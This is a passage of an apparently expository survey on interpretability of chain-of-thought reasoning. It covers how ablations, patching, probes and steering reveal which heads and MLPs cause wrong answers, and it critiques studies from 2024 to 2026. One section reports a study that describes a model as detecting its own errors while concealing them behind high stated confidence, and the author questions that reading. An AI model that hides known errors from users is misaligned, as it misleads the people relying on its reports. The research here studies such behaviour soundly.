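Written steps could correct this error in three ways. The reasoning could change the component's input so that it stops contributing to the wrong answer, which would bring h to about 0 and the margin to +1. The component could still favor the wrong answer but be outweighed, perhaps because the text now contains the number 10 and other heads copy it. If r rises to +6 while h stays the same, the margin is +3. Or the model could reach the answer by a route that bypasses the component, so that the component's output has no effect on the answer.

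The differences show up when a researcher interferes with the component during the reasoning run, either by removing it or by forcing it to produce the output it had in the direct run:

| What reasoning does to the component | Margin after reasoning | Margin with the component removed | Margin with its direct-run output forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silences it | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Outweighs it | +3 | +6 | +3 |
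| Bypasses it | +6 | +6 | +6 |

In Llama-3.2-3B, it seems that a push toward a wrong answer can be either silenced or outweighed without any reasoning. When spaces separated ten apples, the layer 26 MLP raised the logit of 14 relative to that of 10 by 1.75. When commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated them, the model counted correctly, and the MLP instead raised the logit of 10 relative to that of 14 by 2.1 to 4.1. Rewording the question to begin with "how many" also led to the right answer. The MLP still raised the logit of 14 by 1.06 relative to that of 10, but the rest of the network outweighed it.

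Reasoning can hardly bypass this MLP completely at the answer position, because the MLP's output goes straight into the residual stream, and a strong contribution from layer 26 of 28 will almost always affect the model's output. Reasoning could realistically bypass components in earlier layers, whose output later layers may not use, and components that act at positions the answer position no longer attends to.

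### What removing a component can show

A natural experiment has four conditions: the component is intact or removed, and the model answers directly or after reasoning. If the component really causes the error, the results should look like this:

| | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Component intact | wrong | right |
| Component removed | right | right |

Unfortunately, all three accounts predict the same four results, so accuracy can't tell them apart. The margin is more informative. A researcher can calculate

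effect of removal = margin with the component removed − margin with it intact

once for direct answers and once after reasoning. In the invented example, the effect is +3 for direct answers. It stays at +3 after reasoning if the component is outweighed and falls to 0 if reasoning silences or bypasses it. Separating those last two possibilities takes the further step of forcing the component's direct-run output into the reasoning run.

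Researchers can run the same four conditions on a component that supports the right answer. Removing it should make the direct answer wrong, and they can then check whether the model still answers correctly when it reasons. This tests whether reasoning needs a helpful component, which is separate from how reasoning deals with a harmful one.

Removing part of a model's computation throughout a reasoning run can also disrupt the written steps. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that suppressing individual sparse-autoencoder features badly impaired a model's formal output, including its boxed answers, and could make it write uncontrollably long text. It also reports that the model compensated for suppression in thinking mode. Accuracy may therefore drop because the written steps were disrupted, or stay the same because the model compensated.

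### Matching by object or by relation

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-condition experiment of this sort on a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. In the task, which comes from developmental psychology, the model sees two sample images with a made-up name, such as XXX, and must say which of two other images is also an XXX.

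Suppose each sample shows three objects in a row, the outer two small and the middle one large. One choice, called the relational match, has the same pattern but with new shapes and colours. The other, called the object match, reuses objects from the samples in a different pattern. Young children tend to prefer the object match and adults the relational one. Neither choice is strictly wrong, so Minegishi and colleagues report how often a model prefers the relational match instead of calling this accuracy.

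The standard set contains 729 trials, each presented in both orders, so a model that always answers "A" scores exactly 50%. The researchers compared a prompt that forbade reasoning with one that asked for it step by step:

| Model | Relational matches, direct | Relational matches, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2% | 83.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 26.3% | 83.6% |
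| Gemma-4-E4B | 74.3% | 97.9% |
| InternVL3-14B | 54.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.3% | 85.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 99.7% | 100% |

Reasoning greatly raised the scores of several models that often chose the object match, though it slightly lowered the score of Qwen3.5-9B. In the traces, the models typically described the pattern the samples shared and then looked for it in the two choices.

To see how direct answers arise, the researchers compared the residual-stream vectors at the end of each image. In the early layers of Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, the vectors for the samples grouped with the vector for the object match. They grouped with the relational match instead from about 45% of the way through the 4B model and 30% of the way through the 9B model. This switch never occurred in Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose accuracy was at chance.

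Minegishi and colleagues interpret this as competition between two circuits, an early one for objects and a late one for relations. But their scores would tend to suggest competition even if the circuits did not compete, because one score tends to fall when the other rises. Each score measures how well the similarities between six pairs of images fit an ideal pattern, and the two ideal patterns have a correlation of −0.5.

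### Finding the heads behind the choice

Patching provides more direct evidence. The researchers ran Gemma-4-26B on a trial with the relational match as image A, then on the same trial with the object match as image A and the relational match as image B. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the second run into the first, at the position where the model predicts the letter. They counted a head as supporting the relational match if the patch lowered the logit of A relative to B, and as supporting the object match if the patch raised that logit.

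Most heads had little effect. The strongest relational head was head 12 in layer 28 of 30, which changed the margin by about one logit. The strongest object head was head 11 in layer 12. In five other models from three families, tested on 30 trials each, the strongest relational head was always in the second half of the network.

The two runs also differ in which letter the model is about to give, so a head that only carries the chosen letter to the output would look like a relational head in this test, even if other components had made the choice. This is plausible for a head two layers from the end.

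### Reasoning without three relational heads

The experiment with chain of thought used only Gemma-4-26B. Minegishi and colleagues set the output of its strongest relational head to zero, or the outputs of its three strongest. They then ran 30 of the most demanding trials in both orders, which gives 60 judgements per condition:

| Heads removed | Relational matches, direct | Relational matches, after reasoning |
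|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| The strongest relational head | 86.7% | 100% |
| The three strongest relational heads | 50% | 100% |

The researchers conclude that chain of thought bypasses the relational heads and reaches the answer by a separate route that runs through language. Their result supports the bypass, since without the three heads the model could no longer find the relational match directly but could still find it by reasoning. A likely explanation is that once the model has written that both samples show the same pattern of sizes, it can compare words instead of images. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't trace this route.

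The result doesn't show whether reasoning bypasses the source of an error. The experiment removed heads that support the relational match. The heads that push towards the object match, in layers 12, 14 and 15, stayed in place in all six conditions, and nobody measured what they did during reasoning. The table would look the same whether reasoning silenced, outweighed or bypassed them.

Reasoning also had no errors to correct in Gemma-4-26B, which already scored 100% on these trials when it answered directly. The researchers didn't run this experiment on the models with big gains, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-E2B. Heads found in a model that nearly always chooses the relational match may not explain why another model chooses the object match. Zhang, Geng and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-2, where circuits that reproduced right answers often failed to reproduce wrong ones.

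Removing the relational heads lowered the score to 50%, which is chance. If those heads had been suppressing a strong preference for the object match, the score should have dropped towards 0%. The ablated model may have had no preference left, or it may have given the same letter every time, which would also produce exactly 50%. Either would fit with these heads carrying the chosen letter to the output. If they do, written reasoning may help because it names the chosen image in the text, where other heads can copy it.

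This experiment has no comparison with random heads, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop in direct-answer accuracy is specific to the three heads. This matters less for answers after reasoning, whose accuracy didn't drop. Still, a perfect score on 60 judgements is compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%, or somewhat more because the two orders of a trial aren't independent.

The result would also mean little if the ablation covered only the prompt, because the three heads would then have worked normally while the model wrote its reasoning. The code that Minegishi and colleagues describe for their other ablations changes the heads' output at every position it processes. Such a change normally applies to each new token until someone switches it off, so the heads were probably ablated throughout, though the researchers don't state this for the reasoning condition.

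Even if these heads were missing throughout, the result shows only that reasoning can succeed without them. An intact model may still use them when it reasons.

A second experiment suggests that the heads can matter in longer outputs. The researchers removed the same three heads while Gemma-4-26B solved 66 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which a model must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The share of correctly filled cells fell more than when they removed random heads. They describe this as a test without chain of thought, but they prompted the model to be concise and to give its grid "after your reasoning", so some outputs may well have contained written steps. If so, those steps didn't fully make up for the missing heads.

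### Features that both kinds of answer rely on

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with up to 9 billion parameters. It found that many of the internal features behind a model's direct answer matter about as much after the model has reasoned. They should matter less if reasoning led to the answer by an entirely separate route.

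For each question, they recorded the residual stream at the answer position twice, once for a direct answer and once after a chain of thought. A single sparse autoencoder analysed both vectors, which avoids the problem of matching features between two dictionaries. They then took the features active in both runs and subtracted them:

x′ = x − Σ fᵢ · dᵢ, summed over the shared features

where x is the original vector, and f and d are again the features' weights and directions. The effect is the resulting drop in the probability of the model's answer:

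Δp = p(answer | x) − p(answer | x′)

On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, removing the shared features from Qwen3-8B lowered the answer's probability by an average of 0.67 in direct runs and 0.72 after reasoning. Removing an equal number of features that were active only in the run being tested lowered it by 0.17 and 0.07. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the shared features had a much smaller effect, but it was again similar in both modes, at 0.15 and 0.16.

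Wang and colleagues argue that the shared features can't be shallow shortcuts that become irrelevant when the model reasons. That seems right for the questions they studied, but they included only questions on which the direct answer and the answer after reasoning agreed, so that the accuracy gain from reasoning wouldn't distort the comparison. The experiment therefore excludes every case in which reasoning corrected an error, and it can't show what happens to the features that cause those errors.

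Some overlap is also to be expected because both runs produce the same answer, and the researchers intervened only at the position where the model gives it. As one check for trivial explanations, they left out features tied to a particular answer letter, and the results changed little. But when they left out features active on more than 90% of questions, only 30% of the effect in Llama remained on LogiQA. Much of what the two modes share in that model may therefore be general to multiple-choice questions, but in Qwen3-8B the whole effect remained.

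The shared features also tend to be highly active. Removing the same number of the most active features had about the same effect as removing the shared features, so it isn't clear that being shared makes them important.

The close match between the two modes comes from three multiple-choice tests, where direct answers are often already good. When Wang and colleagues removed the most active features from Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the answer's probability fell by 0.19 in direct runs but by 0.74 after reasoning. Part of this difference may arise because direct answers started with a lower probability, which left less room for it to fall. Still, the match may not extend to problems where reasoning helps most.

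These results are compatible with the experiment on the relational heads, because two routes can begin in different places and merge before the output. A model might recognise a pattern by attending to the images in one case and to its own words in the other, then represent the choice in the same way at the answer position. Removing heads tests an early part of the route, while removing features from the final position can also interrupt whatever the two routes share. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

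### An experiment that could decide

To tell whether reasoning silences, outweighs or bypasses the parts that cause wrong direct answers, researchers need questions that a model gets wrong when it answers directly but right after reasoning. Gemma-4-E2B would be a good subject because it chose the relational match on 26.3% of trials when it answered directly and 83.6% after reasoning, and it is small enough to search thoroughly.

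Researchers would first look for the heads that push this model towards the object match, using only trials on which its direct answer changes after reasoning. Removing those heads should change the direct answer to the relational match on new trials, while removing random heads from the same layers should not. Without this step, researchers would not have established what causes the error, so they could not test whether reasoning bypasses it.

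The researchers would next save a successful chain of thought for each trial and replay the same text in every condition. At the answer position, they would measure the margin between the two letters with the object heads intact, with the heads removed, and with the heads forced to produce their output from the direct run. If removal raises the margin as much as it did in direct answers, reasoning outweighs the heads. If removal has no effect but forcing lowers the margin, reasoning stopped the heads from producing that output. If neither has any effect, the final answer bypasses the heads. Mixtures are also possible, for example if the heads lower the margin half as much after reasoning as they did in direct answers.

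Measuring only at the answer position could mislead, because by then the trace usually identifies the matching image and the model has little left to do except copy the letter. Almost any harmful head would appear bypassed. The same measurements are also needed at the point in the trace where the model first selects the matching image, because heads that cause errors can be active during the reasoning and may push the model toward a wrong answer there instead.

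Replay fixes the text, so it can't show whether the object heads change what the model writes. A second version of the experiment would remove or force these heads from the first reasoning token onwards and let the model write freely. If forcing them makes the model describe the objects and overlook the pattern, they influence the answer through the written steps, even if they have no effect on the last token. As a control, the researchers could insert the same heads' output from an unrelated trial to check that a drop in the margin is specific to the object match.

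The counting error in Llama-3.2-3B allows a simpler test because the suspected MLP is close to the output. Researchers could have the model number the apples one by one, then measure whether the MLP still pushes the answer towards 14 when the model gives the total. Commas between the apples were enough to reverse that push, so a numbered list might reverse it too. If the MLP still pushed towards 14 but the model answered 10, the written count would have outweighed the MLP's effect.

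## What goes wrong inside the network during reasoning

Each token in a chain of thought comes from one forward pass, so a component that can cause an error in a direct answer, such as the late MLP that turned ten apples into 14, can also act during reasoning. Later passes then take the wrong token as input, just as they would a correct one. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) describes a problem that Qwen2.5-72B answered with 323 instead of 83. Partway through its solution, the model wrote a minus where the method called for a plus. All its multiplications and additions were correct, including those after the wrong sign.

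### Errors gather at a few kinds of token

Li and colleagues gave four models tasks that repeat one simple step many times. In one task, fifty named people each flip a coin or leave it alone, and the model has to track which side is up. The other tasks include long sums, multiplication of many-digit numbers, and tracing a short program step by step. Worked examples in the prompt led the models to write their steps in a fixed format, so the researchers could sort the mistakes into five to nine types per task.

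One or two types of error usually accounted for most failures. With fifty people, 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's mistakes were wrong names, such as writing "Alexander" when it was Matthew's turn. When it multiplied a three-digit number by a six-digit one, 96.3% of its mistakes came from choosing the wrong digit to multiply by next or shifting a partial result by the wrong number of places. It rarely got the small multiplications wrong. As the problems got longer, the main types of error became more frequent, while the other types combined hardly changed.

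Many of these errors occur because the model fails to find the next item, a problem that also limits how well models count long lists. On the coin flips, however, 72.4% of Llama3-8B's mistakes came at the end, when it incorrectly copied the coin's final state into the answer.

### Heads that favour the wrong token

To see what happens at these positions, Li and colleagues compared ten wrong predictions with ten right ones of the same kind. They first looked for answer-writing heads, which add the predicted token to the residual stream at the last position. A head's score is

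score = (p − p′) / p

where p is the token's logit-lens probability just after a layer's attention step, and p′ is the same probability with that head's output subtracted. If the probability falls from 0.10 to 0.02, the head scores 0.8, which is about the highest average in Qwen2.5-7B. Most of these heads are in layers 20 to 26 of 28, and six of the top ten were the same for right and wrong names.

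In two of these heads, the wrong name's average rank among all tokens was between second and third, and the right name's was about fourth. Li and colleagues conclude that the right answer is present but the wrong one outweighs it. This is only moderate evidence, because a head that copies names from the question would rank many of them highly, including the right one.

Their second search was for processing heads, which influence the prediction indirectly. They removed one head at a time at every position and measured how far the probability of the predicted token fell.

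A few heads in the earliest layers were necessary for any prediction, right or wrong. Apart from those, the heads that supported right names hardly overlapped with the heads that supported wrong names, which Li and colleagues call erroneous processing heads. Removing one of the four strongest erroneous processing heads raised the average probability of the right name by about 0.6. After the removal, 14 of the 15 most important heads were also among the top 15 for names the model had got right without intervention.

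In new samples of coin flips and multiplications, removing one attention head also raised the probability of the correct token in many of the wrong predictions and left most of the correct ones intact. The samples had 100 wrong and 300 correct predictions per task.

It is less clear that these heads compute anything wrong. Three of the four are in the first layer, where heads can read only token embeddings and positions, so they can't yet contain a wrong conclusion about whose turn it is. They probably supply ordinary information that later layers misuse. Removing any one of the four heads often restores the right name, so the wrong name seems to need all four, which suggests that its lead over the right name is fragile.

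### Removing heads while the model writes

Li and colleagues used this result to build a correction method. For each model, they kept eight to ten heads that had caused errors in several tasks, and trained a small language model to pick which of these to remove, given the text so far. The method is applied when the entropy of the next-token probabilities exceeds 0.3, because wrong tokens tend to have higher entropy than right ones. It removes the three best candidates one at a time and takes a majority vote on the next token.

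They also tested an ideal version in which a detector that knows the correct solution marks each error. Average accuracy over the seven tasks was as follows:

| Model | No intervention | Entropy threshold | Ideal detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

Detection is a bottleneck. On the coin-flip task, Qwen2.5-7B's wrong tokens had an average entropy of about 0.10. Entropy can't be negative, so at most about a third of them can have had entropy above 0.3. The threshold raised accuracy from 48.3% to 60.4%, whereas the ideal detector raised it to 81.2%.

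The choice of head matters too, since the trained selector did better than choosing randomly among the candidate heads. Banning the original token and drawing another helped little on the coin flips and lowered accuracy on multiplication. That comparison is a little unfair, because a ban always changes the token, even when it was right.

Even with the ideal detector, more than a third of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were wrong, and Llama3-8B stayed at 0% on multiplication. The practical method raised accuracy by less than 2 points on longer word problems in ordinary language. On three of the tasks, it raised a distilled R1 model's average accuracy from 43.6% to 47.6% and shortened its responses, so the effect isn't limited to models that reason in a fixed format.

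### A wrong sign in a correct calculation

Agarwal and colleagues studied a narrower error in larger models. A determinant is a number calculated from a square grid of numbers, and the usual method breaks it into smaller determinants with alternating signs. Integration by parts, a rule from calculus, adds a minus each time the model applies it:

∫ u dv = uv − ∫ v du

The researchers collected solutions where a number had the wrong sign but the right size, along with correct solutions for comparison. They replayed each solution up to the sign and used the logit lens to track the margin between the written sign and the opposite sign.

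In five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, this margin usually peaked in the last quarter of the network. Among cases with a clear final margin, it peaked there for 72–97% of determinant errors and 70–100% of calculus errors. It peaked just as late for correct signs, except in Gemma's determinants, and four of the five models showed the same pattern on plain subtraction. Late peaks are therefore a feature of writing signs in general.

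Agarwal and colleagues say the network determines the sign in its late layers. However, the logit lens can miss a sign that earlier layers have already determined, so the late peak may only be where an earlier mistake becomes visible.

Agarwal and colleagues then used direct logit attribution to measure how much each MLP adds to the margin between plus and minus. Some late MLPs, which they call stamps, push towards a minus whatever the model is writing. In Qwen2.5-72B, the MLP in layer 75 worked against the plus by an average of 0.72 logits when the model wrote a wrong plus and 1.02 when it wrote a right one. The model still wrote the right pluses because layer 77 counteracted this push. Other MLPs, called amplifiers, strengthen whichever sign is already ahead. In Llama-3.3-70B, the MLP in layer 79 added 2.99 logits to wrong pluses and 3.38 to right ones.

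They found no equivalent stamp for plus, which is consistent with wrong minuses outnumbering wrong pluses by 1,037 to 491. Mathematical text usually marks negative numbers and leaves positive ones bare, which may have biased the models towards minus. But an amplifier strengthens a sign that something else has already favoured, so the cause of the mistakes in Llama must come earlier.

### Subtracting the minus

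To test whether these layers control the sign, the researchers edited the outputs of two late layers per model:

h′ = h − α · (h · d) · d

Here h is a layer's output, and d is a direction of length 1 that raises the score of "−" and lowers that of "+". The part of h along d becomes (1 − α) times its old value. At α = 1 it disappears, and at α = 3 it is reversed and twice as large. The table shows how many signs changed at α = 3:

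| Model | Wrong minuses, determinants | Wrong minuses, calculus | Right minuses, determinants | Right minuses, calculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 54% | 59% | 37% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 76% | 63% | 75% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 81% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28% | 37% | 42% | 0% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 3% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

A random direction of the same size changed only one of 923 wrong minuses. This is a weak control because d comes from the output matrix. Subtracting d near the end lowers the score of "−" almost by definition, while a random direction barely affects that score.

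The edit changed 131 of Llama's 138 correct minus signs on determinants but none of its 72 correct plus signs. The direction therefore represents "minus" regardless of whether the minus is correct, so the same edit corrects some solutions and introduces errors into others.

Copying in activity from correct solutions didn't help either. Replacing the layer 79 output in Llama's wrong runs with an average from correct runs changed 27 of 189 signs. Using an average from only the correct runs with the same written sign changed 8, so most of the first effect probably came from including runs with a written plus.

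### Why Phi-4 resists

Phi-4's errors peaked later than those of any other model, yet the edit changed almost none of them. On determinants, it did lower the wrong minus sign's lead over the plus sign by an average of 8.8 logits, about twice as much as in Llama. But Phi-4's median lead in the exploratory cases was 17.8 logits, which makes the minus more than 50 million times as probable as the plus. Most of the other models had medians between 5 and 8.

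Phi-4 also spreads the computation across about fifteen late MLPs, and the two that the researchers edited supplied only 19% of the MLP contribution on determinants. Replacing the outputs of all fifteen with averages lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits. Self-repair may partly explain this small drop. The drop may also be an artefact, because Phi-4 wrote a minus in nearly nine out of ten determinant cases, so the averages themselves would favour a minus. A much stronger intervention, with α = 12 at a single layer, changed 12 of 57 determinant errors.

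Llama is the clearest amplifier in Agarwal and colleagues' results, yet it had the highest rate of changed signs in calculus. The results therefore don't support their suggestion that this kind of edit affects stamps more than amplifiers. The size of the margin explains Phi-4's behavior better than that distinction does.

The researchers fixed six predictions per model, nearly all with numerical thresholds, before scoring the main test cases. Of the 29 predictions they could score, 23 came true. They had predicted that steering would fail in Phi-4, presumably because the exploratory data already suggested it would. The result is therefore good evidence that the models really differ, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the difference from the circuit's location.

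### Hidden states that predict a wrong answer

Another approach is to look for a general sign of error instead of a particular wrong token. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the residual stream to predict whether a solution would be wrong. On competition mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B, the probe gave a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's ratings of its own confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

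After the first written step, the probe already ranked pairs correctly 79% of the time, compared with 59% for a simple classifier based on the words of that step. Yuan and colleagues describe this as the model detecting errors and concealing them. But the first step often contains no error yet, and the residual stream also holds information about the question, so the probe may partly be detecting how hard the question is.

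One of their own tests supports the reading that the probe detects hard problems. They generated twelve solutions per problem and used the probe to choose the best. At least one solution was right for 88% of the problems, but the probe's choice was right for 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. A probe that detects hard problems would separate right solutions from wrong ones well across different problems, but poorly among attempts at the same problem. But wrong attempts scored higher on average than right attempts at the same problem, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

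The 95% may also be inflated. The probe did best on Qwen2.5-72B, which solved only 33% of the problems, while the 7B model solved 62%. Many of the larger model's solutions may have been cut off at the 512-token limit, which a probe at the last token could easily detect.

### Attempts to repair the reasoning

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal. Subtracting the probe's direction while the model wrote raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and asking the model to revise its solution lowered accuracy by 3. Finally, they mixed hidden states from a correct solution into new attempts at the same problem:

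| Change to the hidden state | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Half replaced by the correct solution's state | 0% | 7% |
| Fully replaced | 35% | 33% |
| Half of the error direction subtracted | 65% | 47% |

The paper concludes that patching destroys the output and that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. The half-and-half mixture did destroy the output, but full replacement did less damage and left the 7B model's accuracy unchanged. The percentages fit samples of about 23 and 15 problems, so the 7B model's rise to 47% would be two extra correct answers.

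The collapse is also weak evidence about the error signal itself, because two solutions to the same problem differ in wording and order. A state from one rarely fits the text of the other, and the average of the two may fit neither. Patching can work when the destination has no reasoning text to conflict with the patched state. For example, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* used states from failed traces to start correct solutions.

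*ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence for the same gap. The researchers trained a model with 3 million parameters on a number puzzle. The model writes each move and marks where it backtracks, so they could calculate at every step whether the solution was still reachable. By the end of a trace, probes ranked right solutions above wrong ones about 94% of the time. Yet none of the directions the researchers found consistently improved the model's reasoning, even when they optimised a direction specifically to make correct final answers more likely.

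### Finding the step that fails

Correcting a long trace also requires knowing where it went wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this with Qwen3 4B and 8B in thinking mode. They generated many continuations from points along each wrong trace and measured V(t), the share of continuations from step t that reached the right answer. The failing step is the first one where

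max V(t′) ≤ 0.1, taken over all steps t′ from t onwards

A temporary dip doesn't count if the trace later recovers. If a trace starts with a good method but later contains an uncorrected sign error, the sign error is the failing step.

A probe predicted whether the final answer was wrong with a ranking score of 81%, but a classifier that used only features of the text, such as sentence lengths and signs of backtracking, reached 77–78%. The probe's advantage is much smaller than the one Yuan and colleagues report, probably because the text classifier was stronger and used the whole trace. No single probe located the failing step better than a rule that picked a late step based on the length of the trace. The 8B probe also scored 81% of the traces with a single failing step as more likely right than wrong.

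Examining how a network's components interact seems to detect reasoning errors better than probing a single vector. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B with sparse, more readable substitutes and mapped how their features influenced each written step. A classifier trained on the structure of these maps gave wrong arithmetic steps a higher error score than right ones 92% of the time, compared with 54% for ordinary probes. On school word problems, the figures were 70% and 56%. The signs of error differed between tasks, and a classifier trained on arithmetic did little better than chance on the word problems.

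The researchers also used the maps to fix an error. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. They found a strongly active multiplication feature in the last layer and set it to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. This is one hand-picked case, and the researchers don't report whether the same edit also blocks correct multiplications.

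### Why finding an error is easier than correcting it

Much of the difference between these studies comes from how far the top token leads the others at the moment of the edit. If only two tokens have a realistic chance, an entropy above 0.3 means that the second has a probability of at least 9% and is within about 2.3 logits of the first. The entropy threshold used by Li and colleagues therefore selects positions where a small change can reverse the order of the top tokens. A typical wrong minus in Phi-4 leads by 17.8 logits and has an entropy of practically zero, so the same detector would miss it.

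Margins may also explain why removing a head can correct wrong names without changing right ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the right names in the coin problems had an average entropy of 0.000, so even a general disturbance would mostly change the wrong ones. Researchers could test this by comparing right and wrong predictions with equal margins. If removing the heads still corrected the wrong predictions and left the right ones unchanged, the heads would be specifically linked to the error.

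An edit also needs to act where right and wrong cases differ. Whether a minus sign is right depends on which term of the determinant it precedes, and the network has to identify that term before the late layers write the sign. By then, the activity looks much the same whether the sign is right or wrong. Earlier layers would be a better place to intervene, but none of these studies has found where the model stops tracking the term correctly.

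Even a successful edit of one token may not correct the answer. Li and colleagues measured final accuracy, whereas Agarwal and colleagues mainly measured whether the sign changed in a replayed solution. When they let models continue writing after a strong edit, many solutions ended without a readable answer, so they couldn't score the results at scale.

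## How different internal routes produce the same answer

Different internal routes can produce the same answer in four ways. Parallel routes may contribute to the answer in the same run, as in Phi-4, which spreads writing a sign across about fifteen MLPs. A backup component may contribute only after something else has failed. A model may use one route when it answers directly and another when it reasons. Minegishi and colleagues use this to explain why Gemma-4-26B could match images without its relational heads once it wrote out steps. Finally, two models may give the same answer, or make the same mistake, through different mechanisms, so a result from one doesn't carry over to the other.

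### When either of two components is enough

In an invented breakdown of the earlier margin between 107 and 110, head A contributes +4 and the rest of the network, apart from head B, contributes −2. If head B is a parallel route, it contributes another +4. If it is a backup, it contributes nothing while A works and +4 once A is gone.

| Heads removed | Margin if B is a parallel route | Margin if B is a backup |
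|---|---|---|
| None | +6 | +2 |
| A | +2 | +2 |
| B | +2 | +2 |
| A and B | −2 | −2 |

In both cases the model answers 107 when either head is missing and 110 when both are. A researcher who removes one head at a time and records only the answer would conclude that neither matters. Recording the margin reveals the parallel route, because removing one head lowers the margin from 6 to 2. But finding the backup requires removing both heads, or removing A and checking whether B's output changes.

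Testing every combination is rarely practical. A model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairs of heads and about 178 million groups of three.

### Parallel routes during a chain of thought

In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave the first account of parallel answer routes during a chain of thought. They studied Llama-2 7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, using puzzles about made-up creatures so that the model couldn't rely on remembered facts. One puzzle states that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, then asks whether Max is bright. After six worked examples, the model writes a chain such as "Max is a lempus. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a tumpus."

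The researchers divided each chain into ten small tasks, each of which involved choosing the next fact, copying it, or drawing a conclusion. For each task, they could replace the outputs of 475 to 663 of the less important heads with averages and still keep 88–100% of the correct predictions.

In the network that remained, the researchers applied the logit lens to each head's output to see which heads wrote the right word. Several did so at once, all from about the sixteenth of the 32 layers onwards. They then worked backwards from these heads, checking which positions each one attended to, what information the vectors there contained, and which earlier heads had written it.

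When the next word should be "tumpus", that word appears in both the question and the reasoning so far, and the traces led to both places. Some traces led to the worked examples, where the same made-up word may occur in an unrelated role, but these became rarer as the chain progressed. Heads that took the word from the model's own reasoning appeared mostly when the model was drawing a conclusion.

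Dutta and colleagues avoided switching the routes off one by one because they expected backups to take over. Their traces show where the right word was available and which heads attended to it, but not how much each route contributed to the prediction. The network they traced was also missing roughly half to two thirds of its heads, so some of the routes may be backups that became active only because those heads were gone. The analysis also leaves out the MLPs. The researchers conclude that the routes implement different algorithms, but two heads that copy the same word from different places could be running the same algorithm on different sources.

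Later interventions support the main claim. In Shan and colleagues' bulleted-list experiment, for example, the model used the original passage as well as the written list to compute some totals. The answer-writing heads that Li and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B were also mostly in later layers.

The survey by Pan and colleagues describes Llama 2 as trying to solve the problem directly from the question while also following the steps. The traces don't establish this, because a head that fetches "tumpus" from the question for the next step isn't solving the whole puzzle.

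### Several paths to one sum or one city

Parallel paths aren't always interchangeable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trace the two paths Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. They mapped how 30 million features influence one another, then tested the maps by changing features in the real model. Zhao and colleagues used a similar mapping method for written steps in Llama 3.1 8B.

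The rough path places the sum near 92. The precise path computes the last digit with something like a memorised addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Both paths are needed to get 95, so damaging either should cause errors, unlike damaging one of two heads that can each produce the answer alone.

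The same table entry is also active outside arithmetic problems. When the model predicts the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it in effect adds 36 to 1959 and gets 1995. Replacing the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. Features can also have opposite effects within one problem. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering "9", but they also supply the 9 it needs to reach 27. Ablating them would remove both effects.

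Two-step recall also involves more than one path. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activates features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. They also found a parallel shortcut that skips the intermediate step.

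So the Texas step can control the answer even though a shortcut exists. It is less clear how much the shortcut normally contributes, because the researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value. This is a stronger intervention than removing the features, and it could override a shortcut that would otherwise have preserved the answer.

These cases are hand-picked successes from a method that gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attends where it does. The cases show that several paths can contribute to one answer, but not how often this happens.

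### Self-repair

Researchers can detect backup behaviour by comparing a layer's direct contribution to the output with the effect of removing that layer. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Hydra Effect* for a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters, using facts such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit, then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

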